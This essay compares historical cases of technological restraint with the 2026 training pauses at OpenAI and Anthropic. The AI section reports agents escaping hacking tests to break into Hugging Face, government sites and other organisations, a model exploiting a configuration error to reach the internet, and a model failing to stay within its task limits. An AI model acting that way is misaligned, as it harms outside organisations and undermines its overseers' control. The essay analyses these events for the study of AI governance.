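In 2022 the founder of Make Sunsets, an American start-up, released balloons containing a little sulphur dioxide in Mexico without asking permission. After this became known, the Mexican government said it would ban such experiments. The company moved its launches to the United States, where it sells "cooling credits" to customers who want to offset their emissions. Tennessee banned geoengineering in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. Many supporters of these laws believed in "chemtrails", the false theory that aircraft are already secretly spraying the public. Bans based on this theory may last for years, but they are not evidence of whether solar geoengineering is dangerous.

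Scientists have criticised the start-ups too. In June 2026, CleanTechnica (2026) quoted a group of scientists who warned against "poorly planned, unmanaged, uncoordinated injections" without any system of governance. They also said that nobody had formally compared how climate models respond to such schemes. That claim is too strong, since modelling groups have run comparisons for more than a decade, though mostly of simplified scenarios.

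Meanwhile, funding for solar geoengineering research has grown. *Geoengineering the stratosphere*, published by Geoengineering Monitor, which opposes the technology, lists a £57 million programme run by a British government agency and a $50 million fund from the Simons Foundation, an American charity. The British programme includes plans for several small outdoor experiments, provided the researchers consult local people first. In October 2025 Stardust, a company founded by Israeli scientists, raised $60 million to develop its own reflective particle, which it hopes to sell to governments.

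Opponents stopped SCoPEx by persuading a university's advisory committee and a Swedish space company, both of which had reputations to protect and no money at stake. A company whose investors expect a return will be harder to stop, and it is not bound by a voluntary norm among scientists. Opponents would need laws to stop such a company, and most countries have none.

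## AI from 2023 to 2026: warnings, incidents and short pauses

The companies that build frontier AI have investors who expect a return, and no law requires them to stop. Even so, in 2026 two of the leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, paused parts of their work for a few weeks at a time. One pause came without any incident, and the others followed incidents that caused outside organisations a lot of trouble but no reported deaths.

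### Two public appeals

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter signed, according to Nautilus, by more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts. They asked every AI lab to pause, for at least six months, the training of anything more capable than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released eight days earlier. They wanted outsiders to be able to verify the pause, and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not quickly agree to pause.

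No leading lab announced a pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the letter lacked technical detail, but also that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time. If so, the company was already doing roughly what the letter asked because it was between large training runs, when a pause can require little change to a developer's plans.

Politicians paid more attention to AI that year, though the popularity of OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, probably mattered at least as much as the letter. In October President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, and in November Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety. Neither required anyone to stop developing AI, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

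On 22 October 2025 the institute went much further, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at almost all mental work. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that the work could be done safely and the public strongly supported it, so it was in effect a moratorium. More than 100,000 people eventually signed the statement, including Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and Geoffrey Hinton, who two years earlier had thought even a pause unrealistic. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign, and no government took up the proposal. That December the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker, sell one of its advanced chips to approved Chinese customers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

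### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. Agents are systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, running programs and using other computers. They got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers to share. According to Fortune (2026), they also broke into four other services, which OpenAI did not name. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

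Anthropic then checked its own tests and disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured evaluations, some as far back as April. It disclosed a fourth incident in September.

The two companies' agents also broke into government websites in the United States and Australia, according to the longer Chinese edition of UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), which draws on Euronews. The Australian case involved a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Other reports say only that the agents probed the American sites.

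These cases were a small part of the total. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI reviewed its agents' past activity and, by late October, had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity.

People could laugh at Sydney, Microsoft's threatening chatbot, because it never acted. The AI agents of 2026 affected organisations that had not agreed to take part in a test, though the harm was mostly intrusions that somebody had to investigate and clean up.

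### What the companies stopped, and for how long

OpenAI first responded to the Hugging Face attack with a narrow pause on using its frontier models in research clusters for runs in which they could execute code. It then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the company as saying it "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" to meet higher security standards. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

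OpenAI also began rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards it requires at each level of capability. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) attributes the rewrite to the attack and to OpenAI's finding that its next model, Astra, might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. OpenAI said the stricter security had brought great cost and delays to its research.

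The technology writer M. G. Siegler thought the whole frontier looked "sort of paused". *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the moment to a yellow flag in motor racing, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. But he admitted that AI companies had no formal agreement to slow down, so any of them could overtake the others at any time. OpenAI began releasing the new model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September.

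On 20 September one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error and briefly got limited access to the internet. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models. (NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, apparently a dropped digit.) About a week later the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its task in internal tests.

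OpenAI ended its September pause on 1 October, resuming training after 11 days, but announced this only on 23 October. It had barred internet access during frontier training, as BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. It had also set teams of agents to look for ways out of its research environments, and they found some, including unknown flaws in open-source software, and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired these and said it had found no easy route that agents could use without its monitors noticing. On 22 October two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, said they had found several more vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. OpenAI alone had decided when its repairs were good enough, though the evaluators' findings don't prove that it restarted too early.

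Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks in August and halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes him as saying that the delay would last "at least six weeks, from November to January".

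| Pause | What stopped | Length | Trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning for models intended for release | Two weeks; longer for the largest run | Attack on Hugging Face |
| Anthropic, August | Riskier training environments and outside hacking tests | Several weeks | Break-ins during tests |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | A model reached the internet |
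| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | None, according to Amodei |

The November delay was meant to give Anthropic time to protect its models from theft and to improve their alignment, meaning how reliably they act as people intend. Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted it. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees will follow. But smaller research runs continue, and Amodei admits in a note to his essay that they will make up for some of the lost time. He says Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

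### Calls to slow down, and the government's answer

By August some people in the industry were talking about "pacing the frontier", and employees of AI companies used the phrase as the title of an open letter. Amodei used it on 12 September in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the speed of development across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, the one step it could take alone. Altman agreed that the industry needed to slow down and promised to match Anthropic's commitment.

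Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI and said the United States would not slow it down. On 29 September he and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord under which each company would have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. The accord is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court, and it does not limit what the companies may build. Nautilus reports that China's government has also refused to slow AI through regulation.

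Amodei's second essay, in November, focused more on legislation. He wants companies to assess risks before each new training run and report serious incidents, and he wants a regulator that can block the release of a dangerous model. He would also make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance. According to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026), Anthropic will start with a 14-day wait of its own. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied the same day by proposing a limit on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, which would rise as safety methods improved. They did not say what the government's role would be or what would happen to a company that exceeded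 the limit.

Congress has produced several bills but no law. Representative Ted Lieu's office has publicised an AI Kill Switch Act in response to the summer's incidents. Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting another bill, the FRONTIER Act, to require more incident reporting and audits of recursive self-improvement, but her Republican co-author had not accepted the changes by the end of November. Restrictions on selling chips to China have better prospects because House leaders of both parties support adding them to the annual defence bill. These restrictions would slow a rival without requiring American companies to build less.

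The politics may change in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress after winning the midterm elections of 3 November. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. Lau and colleagues caution that it is still unclear what the new majority will do. The poll is weak evidence of support for a halt, because voters who dislike a data centre near their homes may not care much about losing control of AI.

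### The November outages

If an AI system caused a serious disaster, people would still have to establish that it had. Americans got some practice at establishing this kind of thing in November 2026.

Between 12 and 17 November, Microsoft's email failed, flights stopped across the country, and systems went down at Apple, the bank JPMorgan Chase, the hotel company Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA). The worst failure was the halt to departures on Friday 13 November, which lasted about four hours. It affected more than 1.5 million passengers, and airlines cancelled over 18,000 flights in three days, according to Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide*. Gulf News' *How a router installation in rural Arkansas brought US air travel to a standstill* puts the cancellations at 16,000 and notes that this was only the second nationwide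 ground stop since the attacks of 11 September 2001.

Many people suspected rogue AI or a foreign attack, but officials quickly denied both. Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, told a House committee on 18 November that he was "98% confident" that no adversary was responsible, and an FBI official said investigators had seen no malicious activity (FOX 5 DC's *Top security officials face tough questions over widespread tech outages*).

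Marcus Rogers, who directs a cyber forensics laboratory at Purdue, asks in the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* how companies could rule out an attack before they knew what had gone wrong. Another expert, T. J. Marlin, called pure coincidence "statistically improbable" and suspected a shared cause. Rogers had a point about the early statements, though engineers can sometimes rule out an intruder before they find the fault. Marlin's argument is weaker without a count of how often large systems fail in an ordinary week, especially since reporters were looking for more failures after the flights stopped.

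On 17 November, Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, offered a less dramatic explanation. He said AI tools now find software flaws much faster than people used to, so companies and agencies rush to repair everything at once, and the repairs break old systems. He compared this to pipes that used to leak once a month and now spring 100 leaks in a day (WTVR's *Warner on recent tech outages*). Bank executives and NSA officials had told Congress much the same, according to a Washington Sun report relayed in Tangermann's *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (2026).

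That headline and the official denials can both be true. On this account, no AI attacked the banks, but they were patching in such a hurry because of AI. The companies' explanations are consistent with this, since a rushed repair can cause the kind of "internal software bug" that JPMorgan reported. They are also consistent with an ordinary mistake, so outsiders could not tell from them whether AI had played any part.

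Warner made an exception for the ground stop, and the inquiry so far supports him. On 1 December Bryan Bedford, the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), told a House subcommittee that a technician in El Dorado, Arkansas, had forced through a router installation without knowing that the fibre-optic line was faulty. The resulting flood of messages overwhelmed the network (FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*). The contractor, L3Harris, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. So the outage that hurt the most people apparently had nothing to do with AI, and the FAA needed nearly three weeks to reach even a preliminary finding.

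Meanwhile, the FBI warned that hackers had been using an AI system called ARTEX against organisations in many industries since at least August, and Google said it had seen the first attacks that AI carried out without human involvement. *Trust, but prepare* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) sorts the recent trouble into old equipment, rushed repairs, ordinary hacking and AI-driven attacks. An outage can look the same to the public whichever of these caused it. If an AI system had directly caused one of the November failures, people might have blamed a faulty router for weeks.

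Officials have mostly responded by investigating and strengthening defences. The FAA suspended further router installations, and on 2 December Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked for an independent investigation of L3Harris and an audit of the FAA's supervision. Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged a national effort against AI-enabled attacks (Greig and Smalley 2026, *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems*). More than two dozen House members have joined a new AI caucus that plans to assess the causes of AI failures as they happen. Warner, who will chair the Intelligence Committee from January, wants to require companies to disclose AI vulnerabilities (Walsh 2026, *Sen. Mark Warner doesn't believe rogue AI or a foreign actors are behind the outages*). On 2 December the administration announced work with AI companies to protect critical infrastructure,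 but said that AI advances do not present "an immediate and widespread threat" (The Blaze 2026, *'Critical': Feds urge immediate nationwide update to critical cyber systems*).

None of these measures would slow AI development. Some could speed it up, because the obvious defence against attackers who use AI is to give defenders better AI. Warner expects systems to be safer once the repairs are done. Frightening events can therefore strengthen the case for building more capable systems, as Sputnik did for rockets.

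### Whether a slowdown serves the leading firms

Some people suspect that OpenAI and Anthropic want a slowdown because it would protect their lead. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to win rules that would hold back its competitors. In October 2026, somebody leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, which gave critics more to criticize. According to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, one of the company's lobbyists then promised to revise the bill's language on overriding state laws.

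The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts this account. He argues that companies usually capture their regulators slowly and in private, whereas people are debating AI in the open and much of the public distrusts the industry. Amodei's November proposals also make capture look less likely. He wants federal law to be a minimum that states may exceed, and the rules to apply only to companies at or near the frontier. But he took that position on state law after the leak, and he lets a regulator decide where the frontier begins, and therefore how many smaller companies have to comply.

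The labs also have a simpler, financial motive for slowing down. Each new generation of models costs far more than the last, so Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, thinks a slower race would make it easier for the labs to show investors a profit. Anthropic had first sold shares to the public on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion, and its share price rose 16 per cent on the day of Amodei's essay. Investors evidently did not panic about the delay, though a favourable broker's report and the company's addition to a major share index may explain part of the rise. Opponents of a slowdown also have financial interests. Jensen Huang, who disagrees with Amodei and Altman, is chief executive of Nvidia, which sells AI chips.

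Self-interest explains the calls for legislation better than it explains the pauses. A law would bind competitors, but a company that stops alone gives them time to catch up. Amodei points out that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so losing six weeks is a real sacrifice if Anthropic cannot make up the time with smaller runs. The companies also cannot easily agree to stop together, because that might count as an illegal cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be allowed.

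### How much restraint the incidents produced

AI development can be interrupted, at least briefly, without a catastrophe. Incidents that caused no mass harm led OpenAI to stop valuable work twice in two months, and Anthropic later delayed its next model when nothing had gone wrong.

But OpenAI's pauses resemble an airline grounding its planes to fix a faulty part. The company stopped because its agents could escape, fixed the escape routes it found, and went back to training more capable models. It did not conclude that such models were too dangerous to build. Anthropic's November delay comes closer to holding back because of what a model can do, since the company decided that the next generation needed a higher standard than it could yet meet. However, Anthropic both sets that standard and judges whether it has met it.

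The 2023 letter asked every lab to pause for six months, with outside verification. OpenAI's two main pauses lasted 25 days in total and applied only to OpenAI, and nobody outside the company could order it to extend them. By early December 2026, no incident had led to a binding halt anywhere. It is too soon to rule one out, because the Hugging Face attack had happened less than five months earlier, and the fallout scare of 1954 took nine years to lead to a treaty. Amodei now proposes that Congress forbid companies from training models above a given level of capability without matching safeguards, which would be the first binding limit of this kind. The newly elected Congress, chosen partly on the issue of AI, could pass it without waiting for a disaster, but Trump would have to sign it or two-thirds of each chamber would have to override his veto.

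## What the cases have in common, and how far they apply to AI

The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic came after far less harm than the ban on poison gas did, but they lasted weeks rather than decades. The table compares them with the earlier cases, including two from the nuclear age in which governments refused restraint.

| Case | Harm beforehand | Evidence | Who held back | Rivals bound? | Substitute? | Could others check? | How long it lasted |
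| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use of gas, 1925 | About 90,000 deaths | War | States | Only while enemies complied | High explosive | Use, but not stocks | To the present, with serious breaches |
| Possession of chemical weapons, 1993 | The same, plus Halabja | War | States | Nearly all | Other weapons | Yes | Since 1997, with breaches |
| International control of the atom, 1946 | At least 110,000 deaths | War | Nobody | No | None | Only with intrusive inspections | Never began |
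| Hydrogen bomb, 1949-50 | None | Calculation | Nobody | No | Atomic bombs | Tests, probably | Never began |
| Nuclear testing, 1958-61 | One disputed death, many illnesses | Fallout | Three powers | By separate promises | None | Partly | Nearly three years |
| Partial test ban, 1963 | The same, plus the Cuban near miss | Fallout | Most states | Not France or China | Underground tests | Yes | Since 1963 |
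| Spread of nuclear weapons, 1968 | Hiroshima, 23 years earlier | Forecasts, China's test | States without the bomb | Members only | Allies' protection, for some | Partly | Since 1970, with one defector |
| Biological weapons, 1969-72 | None that prompted it | Policy review | United States, then others | On paper | Nuclear weapons | No | Since 1969 in the United States; broken at once by the Soviet Union |
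| Blinding lasers, 1995 | None | Foreseeable injuries | States | Members only | Other lasers | Barely | Since 1995 |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974-75 | None | Hypothesis | Scientists | By reputation | Safer experiments | Through publication | Seven months |
| Heritable gene editing, 2015 | None | Unresolved safety problems | Scientists | No | Often | Not in advance | Three years to the first breach |
| Gain-of-function research, 2012-17 | None | Experiments, laboratory mistakes | Scientists, then the US government | No | Safer studies | Through grants | One year, then three |
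| Mirror life, 2024 | None | Theory | Scientists | No | Mirror molecules | Not yet | Untested |
| CFCs, 1987-90 | No identifiable victims | Theory, then measurement | States and companies | Yes | Partly ready | Mostly | Since 1987 |
| Nuclear power | None in Austria; major accidents before the Italian and German decisions | Accidents, older fears | Voters and governments | No | Coal and gas | Yes | Decades in some countries |
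| Solar geoengineering | None | Theory | Scientists and universities | No | Cutting emissions | Large-scale use, yes | So far, but weakening |
| AI company pauses, 2026 | Intrusions, no known deaths | Incidents, or none | Two companies | No | Smaller training runs | Barely | 11 days to at least six weeks |

In most of these cases, people restrained a technology without a catastrophe. Catastrophes did precede the restraints on poison gas, and on nuclear power in Italy and Germany. But after Hiroshima, governments seriously discussed restraint and then built more bombs. Japan's germ attacks in China also failed to produce restraint, and they made American officials more interested in germ weapons. So restraint does not require a catastrophe, and a catastrophe may not be enough to produce it.

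Most of this restraint was short, required giving up little, or both, so it does not settle the question for AI. A halt to AI would require all the leading developers to stop. Only the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and CFCs come close to achieving that, and the Soviet Union violated the biological weapons treaty. The chemical weapons treaty came decades after those weapons had caused a catastrophe, and the other two treaties did not depend on one. But none of these technologies looked likely to decide a war or transform the economy. The hydrogen bomb did look decisive, and it was built even though scientists foresaw the danger. There is therefore no clear example, with or without a catastrophe, of all the leading developers giving up something they valued as much as governments and companies now value frontier AI.

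The amount of harm is also a poor guide to how long restraint lasts. The test ban of 1963, the Montreal Protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention have all lasted for decades. Each treaty bound most rivals, and its members could check on one another and had alternatives to what it banned. Scientists' moratoriums, which bound rivals only through reputation, were much shorter or were soon broken. The American decision to give up germ weapons is an exception because it has lasted without any checks, but the United States still had its nuclear weapons.

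### Five conditions for an agreement

One review of warning shots compares Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and Covid-19, and asks when such events lead to international agreements. It finds that five conditions help:

- a trusted institution already exists that can bring governments together and draft a treaty;
- people can clearly attribute the harm to a cause;
- the harm crosses borders;
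- governments' political interests are aligned;
- somebody has a solution ready.

Chernobyl met all five conditions, and governments agreed on two conventions within five months. Three Mile Island hurt no other country and led to no treaty. But the conditions come from a handful of events, so they fit those events better than they fit others. The three powers that negotiated the 1963 test ban needed no international institution. Governments banned biological weapons without any shock to attribute to them. They signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had established what caused the ozone hole, and while the main substitute coolant for refrigerators still needed years of safety tests.

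Hiroshima is harder to reconcile with the view that preparation is enough. Nobody doubted what had caused the destruction, the United Nations came into being that October, before talks on control began, and American officials had a detailed plan by the following March. The plan failed because Soviet and American interests conflicted. Aligned politics therefore looks like the most important of the five conditions, but it is also the easiest to read into events afterwards, since people tend to conclude that interests were aligned because governments signed. To use the condition for prediction, we would have to ask beforehand what each government would lose by keeping its promise. By that measure, the 1963 treaty would have looked much more promising than the Baruch Plan, because it let both superpowers keep testing underground.

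AI meets few of the conditions at present. Experts at a workshop reported by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) noted that no international mechanisms for governing AI exist. The November outages in the United States showed how long it can take to trace even a faulty router. Many proposals exist, but nobody has tried the more ambitious ones. The US and Chinese governments both see reasons to keep developing AI.

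The five conditions also concern agreements of any kind, including those that require very little, such as the Chernobyl conventions, which closed no reactors. An agreement to stop building something valuable would presumably need the same conditions in a stronger form.

### Covid-19

Covid-19 is a test of whether enough harm can make up for missing conditions. The World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone. The organization's members agreed in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic treaty and adopted one in May 2025. The treaty has no means of enforcement, and the United States has stayed out. Members also put off one of the hardest decisions, how countries should share samples of new germs and the vaccines made from them.

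The SARS outbreak of 2003 killed fewer than 800 people, yet two years later governments agreed on stronger binding rules for reporting outbreaks. They were revising existing rules, which is easier than writing a treaty. Still, a far deadlier outbreak did not produce a faster or much stronger agreement.

Political interests conflicted throughout the pandemic. Rich countries bought up vaccines for their own citizens, and the international scheme for sharing them fell well short of its aims. Blame was also hard to assign, because people still disagree about where the virus came from. If everyone had blamed a laboratory, governments would have been under much more pressure to restrict research on dangerous viruses. The United States did not again stop funding the riskiest studies until 2025.

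The pandemic did show how strongly an existing restriction can hold under pressure. In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to see whether a vaccine works. AI Impacts estimates that such trials could have brought Covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. But researchers ran the first Covid trial of this kind only after regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual methods. Past abuses had made medical ethics boards very cautious, and the pandemic did not quickly change that, even though it gave them a strong reason to relax.

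Covid-19 is an imperfect precedent for AI because a virus is not a technology that anybody wants, and because most of the treaty is about preparing for the next outbreak, with little about giving anything up. But that makes the result more discouraging, since governments struggled to agree even on preparations that would benefit all of them.

### How certain a danger must be

Experimenters can repeat a game with a smaller risk, which historians cannot do with the ozone negotiations. In 2008 Manfred Milinski, a German biologist, and colleagues published an experiment in which students played a game about preventing dangerous climate change. They divided the students into 30 groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the group had paid at least €120 by the end, everyone kept whatever they had left. If not, everyone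 risked losing all of it. The students did not get their payments back in either case.

The researchers told ten groups that the risk of losing everything was 90 per cent, ten that it was 50 per cent and ten that it was 10 per cent.

| Risk if the group fell short | Groups that reached €120 | Expected money left if everyone pays €20 | Expected money left if nobody pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
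| 90 per cent | 5 of 10 | €20 | €4 |
| 50 per cent | 1 of 10 | €20 | €20 |
| 10 per cent | None | €20 | €36 |

Half the groups failed even when the danger was nearly certain and cooperation would have left each student five times better off on average. At 10 per cent, the group did better on average by taking the chance, because preventing the loss cost each student half of their money. The last row therefore doesn't show that people ignore a 10 per cent risk. If prevention had cost €1 each, paying would have made sense. Biologists paused their recombinant DNA work without a good estimate of the risk, but they gave up little by doing so.

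The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied a different kind of uncertainty, about where the threshold for disaster lies. In experiments published in 2012, groups of ten students had to contribute enough money to prevent a disaster. When they knew that the threshold was 150 units, most groups succeeded, even if they did not know exactly how much the disaster would cost them. When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, cooperation collapsed. In a 2014 study, Barrett and Dannenberg varied this range and found that groups often succeeded when it was narrow and nearly always failed when it was wide.

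A simple calculation shows why. Suppose you are one of ten players who will each lose €15 in a disaster, and one unit of prevention costs €1. If the threshold for preventing the disaster is exactly 150 units and the others have contributed 149, one more unit saves you €15, so you should pay. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more unit reduces the risk by only about one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to you but €1.50 to the group. The group would be better off if everyone paid, but each player does better by leaving it to the others.

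These experiments isolate the effect of certainty, which is not possible with historical cases because the stakes and the politics change at the same time. But students playing for small sums are a poor model of governments. In some ways the games were easier than an agreement on AI would be. The players all had the same amount to lose, could see what the others had paid, and could not gain wealth or power by being the first to cause the disaster. The games were harder in another way, because the players could not punish free riders. Governments can, as they did under the Montreal Protocol by restricting trade with countries outside it.

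Uncertainty about the threshold is probably the more serious problem for AI. Even people who agree that a sufficiently capable system could escape human control disagree about how capable it would have to be, so a developer can always hope that the next model will fall below the threshold. Uncertainty about the size of the loss mattered much less in these experiments, which suggests that researchers might do more for cooperation by narrowing the range of plausible thresholds than by making the possible disaster sound worse.

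### Why the cases cannot give a success rate

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, has collected about 160 candidate cases of technological restraint. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), he argues that restraint has been more common than people assume. Governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons, which would have spread "death dust" without a nuclear explosion. Edward Teller, who championed the hydrogen bomb, planned a 10-gigaton bomb, around 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it.

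Maas is right to call these cases candidates, because some of them barely involve restraint. English investors long avoided mechanical sawmills because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Rivalry within the government delayed India's nuclear programme. Maas also includes Project Westford, an American plan to bounce radio signals off a belt of copper needles in orbit. Engineers put hundreds of millions of needles into space in 1963, but communications satellites soon did the job better. This could count as a victory for public pressure, since astronomers had protested loudly, or as an ordinary case of a better technology replacing a worse one.

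AI Impacts keeps a separate list with a narrower definition in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. A case counts if somebody could expect to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would not fall directly on them. The researchers look for possible cases by brainstorming, asking other people and searching the literature, then choose promising ones to study.

Looking for cases of restraint is a sensible way to find out how restraint happens, but not how often. To calculate a success rate, you would need a list of all the dangerous technologies that people were tempted to build, including those they built without much discussion, and nobody has one. The cases in the table have the same weakness, since people remember them because they were dramatic or seem relevant to AI.

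A list of known cases could also err in the other direction by being too short, even though the people who compiled it were looking for successes. Maas points out that people remember dangerous weapons and failed treaties more readily than a machine that nobody built. Some decisions to stop also left no public record.

Hindsight also makes abandoned technologies look less tempting than they were. When a government drops a weapon, people assume that it never worked, or that the government saw no chance that it would. Germ weapons now look nearly useless to a superpower, but Nixon gave them up just after American trials had shown that they worked. We never find out how useful an abandoned technology would have become after another thirty years of investment.

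Researchers can also overestimate how tempting a technology is, especially one like geoengineering, whose benefits hardly anyone could collect. AI Impacts considers this possibility the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation.

One good example can still refute the claim that costly restraint always requires a catastrophe, and CFCs provide one. But the list of 160 candidates is not a sound basis for estimating the odds that governments will stop AI.

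### What carries over to AI

Maas names several features that helped governments or companies hold back on their own in the past. The technology had a long and uncertain path to success with nothing profitable to sell along the way, a single institution controlled it, or the public disliked it. In 2022, he thought these features were absent or weaker in AI. The public has since become warier of AI, but companies now have even more to sell while they develop it.

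CFCs brought in about 2 per cent of DuPont's sales, whereas AI models are nearly all of Anthropic's business. If development halted, Anthropic could keep selling its existing models, but it would lose the growth its investors paid for, and probably its lead once slower competitors caught up. AI Impacts expects companies to capture the value of AI more easily than anyone could capture the value of nuclear power or geoengineering, so they will be more strongly tempted to develop it.

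Private ownership makes a halt harder because companies lobby, compete for customers and cannot easily agree among themselves to slow down. But it also helps, because a government has authority over its own companies that it does not have over a foreign army. Congress could order OpenAI to stop training new models, a power Truman lacked over Stalin's hydrogen bomb program, but it would still need a way to deal with AI development in China.

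Past treaties were also slow. The Montreal Protocol came thirteen years after the first warning about CFCs, nearly four times as long as OpenAI took to get from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra. The ozone negotiators could start with modest cuts and deepen them later because each year of delay did only a little more damage. AI Impacts observes that most past risks grew with how much of a technology people built, so two nuclear plants are about twice as dangerous as one. But a single powerful AI system might endanger everyone. If so, restraint that is 95 per cent effective, which would be excellent for CFCs, could still fail completely for AI.

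A halt would stop only the training of more capable AI systems and leave existing uses alone, so AI's wide usefulness is a weaker objection than it first appears. Nobody could ban AI outright, as states banned sarin, because hospitals and banks use the same models as hackers. Deciding which training to stop would still be difficult, since one model can be both useful and dangerous. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a factory keep a toxic chemical for a peaceful purpose, but a developer cannot train a model that can be used only for peaceful purposes.

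The most encouraging similarity to the successful cases is that the chip supply is concentrated in a few companies. Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train frontier AI, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced ones, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print them. This supply chain is even more concentrated than the CFC industry was. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history and found that several treat chips much as the nuclear treaties treat bomb material, as the scarce ingredient that inspectors could track.

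But the comparison has limits. Companies already own huge numbers of chips, and restrictions on sales give China a reason to build its own. AI Impacts warns that a data centre training a new AI model may be difficult to tell from one updating a search engine, whereas a nuclear plant is obvious long before it is finished. Once someone has trained a model, copying it doesn't take a large data centre. Controls on chips could help to verify a halt to very large training runs, but they would do much less about stolen models or methods that need fewer chips.

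### The dispute over the nuclear comparison

People in AI compare it to nuclear weapons more than to anything else. In September 2026 an article in Foreign Affairs criticized the comparison. According to the Russian version in Minval, an Azerbaijani news site, the article argues that inspectors can count and track nuclear material far better than they can the components of AI, and that private companies are developing AI faster than governments can regulate it. Digi24's *Norocul se poate epuiza*, a Romanian account of the article, adds that people can copy, move and adapt AI models.

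The article also argues that admirers of nuclear arms control give it too much credit. Israeli air strikes destroyed the Iraqi and Syrian nuclear programmes. Argentina and Brazil gave theirs up after becoming democracies, while Sweden and Switzerland did so because of the cost. The world also avoided nuclear war partly by luck. During the Cuban missile crisis, an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and the fighters sent to escort it home carried nuclear weapons.

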